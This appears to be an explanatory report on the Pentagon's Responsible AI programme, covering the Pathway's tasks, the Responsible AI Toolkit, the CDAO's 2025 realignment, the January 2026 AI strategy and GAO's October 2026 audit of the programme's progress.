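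Components had to find their own staff and other resources for their tasks, so a service with other priorities could easily put the work off. Although Hicks had asked for timelines, many tasks had no due date, so no office could be judged late on them. One line of effort did call for performance metrics. Staheli said she wanted to know whether the work was "having an impact" as well as how many tasks were complete.

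### Six of the 64 tasks

Line 1.1.2 required each component to have an RAI lead. CDAO officials told GAO that this was one of the first tasks the components finished. Components could hire someone or designate an existing employee, so some may have done little more than add the role to an employee's duties. Still, each component now had someone whose job included advancing the other tasks.

Line 1.1.6 concerned channels for staff to report worries about AI. The task addressed a gap, because the JAIC had expected its Champions to escalate problems but had given them no power to act. It is unclear whether the channels exist. On a web page about AI readiness, the CDAO asks organisations whether they have "a clear line of accountability" for what their AI produces, but does not say what that line should be.

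Under line 1.4.1 the department had to consider whether weapons needed a separate ethics review. Military lawyers already checked new weapons against the law of war. Since 2012, Directive 3000.09 had also required senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. An ethics review might have caught lawful but unwise uses, but it would have added another approval to a slow process.

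The department revised the directive in January 2023. The new version requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with the five principles and the Pathway, but it does not create a separate ethics review. The department thus seems to have decided against one, though it is unclear whether line 1.4.1 led to that decision. The revision was probably the programme's strongest formal result, because components have to follow a directive.

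Line 3.1.1 called for standard contract language, which could have spared each programme office from negotiating separately over matters such as training-data records. In December 2022 Staheli's team was working on the acquisition tasks with Tradewind, a department initiative for buying AI. That work had not yet produced department-wide guidance when GAO checked in June 2023. In GAO's later survey, an Air Force respondent complained of having too little information about the data, algorithms or characteristics of companies' proprietary models. In January 2026 the department ordered a standard clause for AI contracts, but for a very different purpose.

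Line 3.2.1 covered data cards and model cards, which the JAIC had begun to try out under Patel. The Responsible AI Toolkit, released on 14 November 2023, includes both. The CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023) calls the toolkit "a key deliverable" of the Pathway. The CDAO's slide presentation *DAGR SHIELD and the DoD RAI Toolkit* lists both kinds of card among its example tools, along with harms analyses, lists of common failures and executive dashboards.

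The core of the Toolkit is a six-step assessment called SHIELD, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Defense Releases AI Toolkit* (2023). A team building the invented gearbox tool would start by working out which principles, laws and risks applied to it. The team would then turn these into requirements it could check, make improvements, evaluate the result, keep records and monitor the tool in use. A companion guide helps teams identify risks. The second step involves the measurement problem that Jane Pinelis had described in 2020, but each team has to solve it for itself. The Toolkit is voluntary.

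Line 6.3.1 provided for yearly Responsible AI Champions courses. It is unclear whether any took place. When Staheli described her education plans six months after the Pathway came out, she spoke of a new curriculum for the whole department and did not mention the Champions.

### Staheli's tenure and the office's place in the department

Staheli was a different kind of leader from Patel and put most of her effort into tools. She had trained in software engineering and human factors, the study of how people interact with technology, and had led research groups at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. In her December 2022 interview she promised a basic version of a tool suite within a year, and the Toolkit appeared after 11 months. She also planned an academic consortium and pilot programmes to test outside tools.

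She later moved to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Constellation Research. By late 2024 Matthew K. Johnson was the Pentagon's RAI director. Breaking Defense reported that his office had published or was preparing versions of the Toolkit for the intelligence agencies, civilian departments and allies. The outlet described the original as "essentially an interactive digital checklist". The CDAO also produced a toolkit for generative AI, with 33 additional tools and a guide to deciding whether generative AI was needed at all. Other governments and agencies could hardly have borrowed from the programme without this work, which is the clearest sign that people outside the programme found its output useful.

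Responsible AI had meanwhile become a small part of a large office. When the CDAO absorbed the JAIC in 2022, it also took over supervision of the Defense Digital Service, a team of software specialists, and began working closely with the department's chief data officer. The CDAO's duties included AI policy, building digital infrastructure and sending technical help in a crisis. Its one advantage was that its head reported directly to the deputy secretary. Hicks later said she had wanted an "empowered" CDAO, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025).

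The CDAO lost that advantage on 14 August 2025, when Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed it under the under secretary for research and engineering. Feinberg wrote in a memo that the move would tie AI research more closely to its use in the field and speed up delivery. The Congressional Research Service called it "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's first director, thought people in the department would see the change as a sign that AI was no longer a priority.

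His worry had a precedent. The Defense Innovation Unit had once reported to the same under secretary, and senior officials reportedly said that this had "impeded its influence". Congress later made its director report straight to the secretary. But Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting principal deputy, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the realignment had helped the office "move much more quickly" in delivering AI to users. The effect on Responsible AI was probably worse, since a dispute with a military service now had to pass through another official before it reached the deputy secretary.

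### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth signed a six-page AI strategy for what the administration now also calls the Department of War. Under the strategy, the department was to become an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). One of its paragraphs dealt with Responsible AI, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

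That paragraph rules out models with ideological "tuning" and calls for models free from "usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". AI companies set these constraints, often in published lists of prohibited uses. Hegseth gave the acquisition under secretary 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The new clause requires companies to drop some of their own restrictions, whereas in 2020 the JAIC used contracts to ask companies how they would meet the department's ethical principles.

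The strategy neither mentions nor revokes the five principles or the Pathway. The department can still choose not to use AI in some lawful ways, even if a company has promised to allow any lawful use, so the clause and the principles can coexist. But the Defense Innovation Board wrote the principles for questions that the law might not settle. The new strategy's account of Responsible AI gives officials no reason to ask those questions, and Hegseth also told the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the strategy.

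Other parts of the strategy may matter more in practice. It lists testing and certification among the areas where "blockers" cause delays, and it sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The Pathway is not a statute, so the board could presumably waive requirements based on it. The strategy also calls for giving users the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release, which leaves little time to test a model for a particular military use.

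Defense One (2026) counted Responsible AI among the blockers that the strategy meant to eliminate. The strategy itself is less specific. It lists data sharing, security approvals, testing, contracting and hiring, along with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which could cover almost anything.

President Trump's national security memorandum on AI, signed in June 2026, was closer to the older language. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), it called for faster adoption but also for "robust, steerable, controllable" systems and clear accountability. These aims overlap with the "reliable", "governable" and "responsible" principles.

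### The audit of October 2026

GAO published its study of the programme on 14 October 2026, after about two years' work. It surveyed ten components between June and August 2025: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, and the three defence agencies for intelligence, mapping and threat reduction. Each answered questions about one of its uses of AI, such as automatic target recognition.

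| Subject | Answers about the ten uses |
|---|---|
| Governance tenet | All ten components had taken at least one step |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up in guidance |
| Monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven expected it to be continuous, three did not know |
| Operational risks | Six had identified some, four had not |
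| Requirements that matched the tenets | Four saw none |

GAO warned that these results do not generalise to the whole department. CDAO officials had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and thought the real number was higher. The respondents also described their own organisations' work. They answered before the January 2026 strategy existed, so the survey cannot show what the strategy changed.

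The most worrying result is that four saw no matching requirements. Requirements determine what a contractor has to build and what testers check, so a principle missing from them can easily drop out of a project. But Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that some of the projects were at an early stage and that the tenets came from a memo, not a formal instruction, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The answers about risk are hard to interpret because finding risks is part of responsible development, and the four who had found none may have looked less hard.

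For the programme as a whole, GAO relied on the CDAO's own records. In April 2026, nearly four years after the Pathway was published, 29 of its 64 lines of effort were incomplete according to those records, leaving 35, or about 55 per cent, complete. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), the department had planned to finish 56 per cent by the end of September 2024, 76 per cent a year later and 84 per cent by September 2026. If so, the department was still just short of its first target a year and a half after the deadline.

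A count of tasks is a crude measure because it gives naming an RAI lead the same weight as writing contract language for the whole department. It also leaves out partial progress, and some of the 29 may have been nearly done. Bureaucracy Times reported GAO's finding that the CDAO tracked finished tasks but had no metrics for the implementation of Responsible AI itself. In 2022, Staheli had wanted to measure that implementation.

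The RAI Working Council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials told GAO that other work had taken priority, including the generative AI toolkit and a government-wide effort on managing AI risks. This explanation has some merit because both were Responsible AI work. In its *Statement on DoD 2024* (2024), the Department of Defense said it was co-chairing a White House group that was adapting the Toolkit for other federal agencies. But officials from four of the department's own components told GAO that they had run into problems during the gap that collaboration would have helped with. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating Pathway tasks, and the Air Force struggled to learn how other components were handling governance while it built its own. The council has resumed its meetings but still has no charter setting its members' duties or how often they meet, and GAO thinks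 it could lapse again.

Staffing probably explains much of this. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for the Responsible AI Division, including one for an AI ethicist, but only three were filled in February 2026. According to Bureaucracy Times, GAO did not identify the seven vacancies, so it is unclear whether the department had the ethicist Shanahan promised in 2019. CDAO officials said they were unlikely to fill the posts while the office was restructuring after its move. That left three people to support an organisation of three million, and respondents told GAO that more access to staff with Responsible AI expertise would help them. The Toolkit also did not reach everyone who might need it. A Marine Corps respondent said that Responsible AI tools were unavailable on classified systems.

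GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter and deal with the division's workforce needs. The department agreed with both recommendations by email but had carried out neither by 22 October, only eight days after publication. GAO's recommendations from previous audits on collaboration and the AI workforce were still open in May 2026, and GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to act on them.

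### The dispute over speed

Supporters of the Pathway think that responsible practice makes adoption faster. Radha Plumb, then head of the CDAO, said that speeding up the use of AI "requires that our leaders and warfighters trust AI-enabled tools". This is plausible, since mechanics who distrust the gearbox scores will keep inspecting at fixed intervals, however quickly the tool reached them. But the argument rests on how people are likely to behave, and neither Plumb nor Staheli offered a comparison between projects that used the Toolkit and projects that did not.

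Hegseth takes the opposite view. His strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and in a speech at SpaceX that month he complained of "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years". He gave no data on the trade-off either. The programme's history offers him some support, since the Pathway came out eight months late and its council then stopped meeting for much of a year. These delays show that the people writing the rules were slow, but not that they slowed down anyone building AI. With three staff, a voluntary toolkit and no power to stop a project, they probably could not have done so very often. The same weakness counts against the Pathway's supporters, because a programme with so little reach cannot have built much trust.

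The two sides also mean different things by speed. Hegseth ordered the CDAO to measure how fast the strategy's main projects deploy AI, whereas the Pathway is about whether people are willing to use AI once it is deployed. But Hegseth also ordered measurements of how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions. If the CDAO recorded which of those systems had gone through the Toolkit's assessment, it could begin to test the Pathway's claim.
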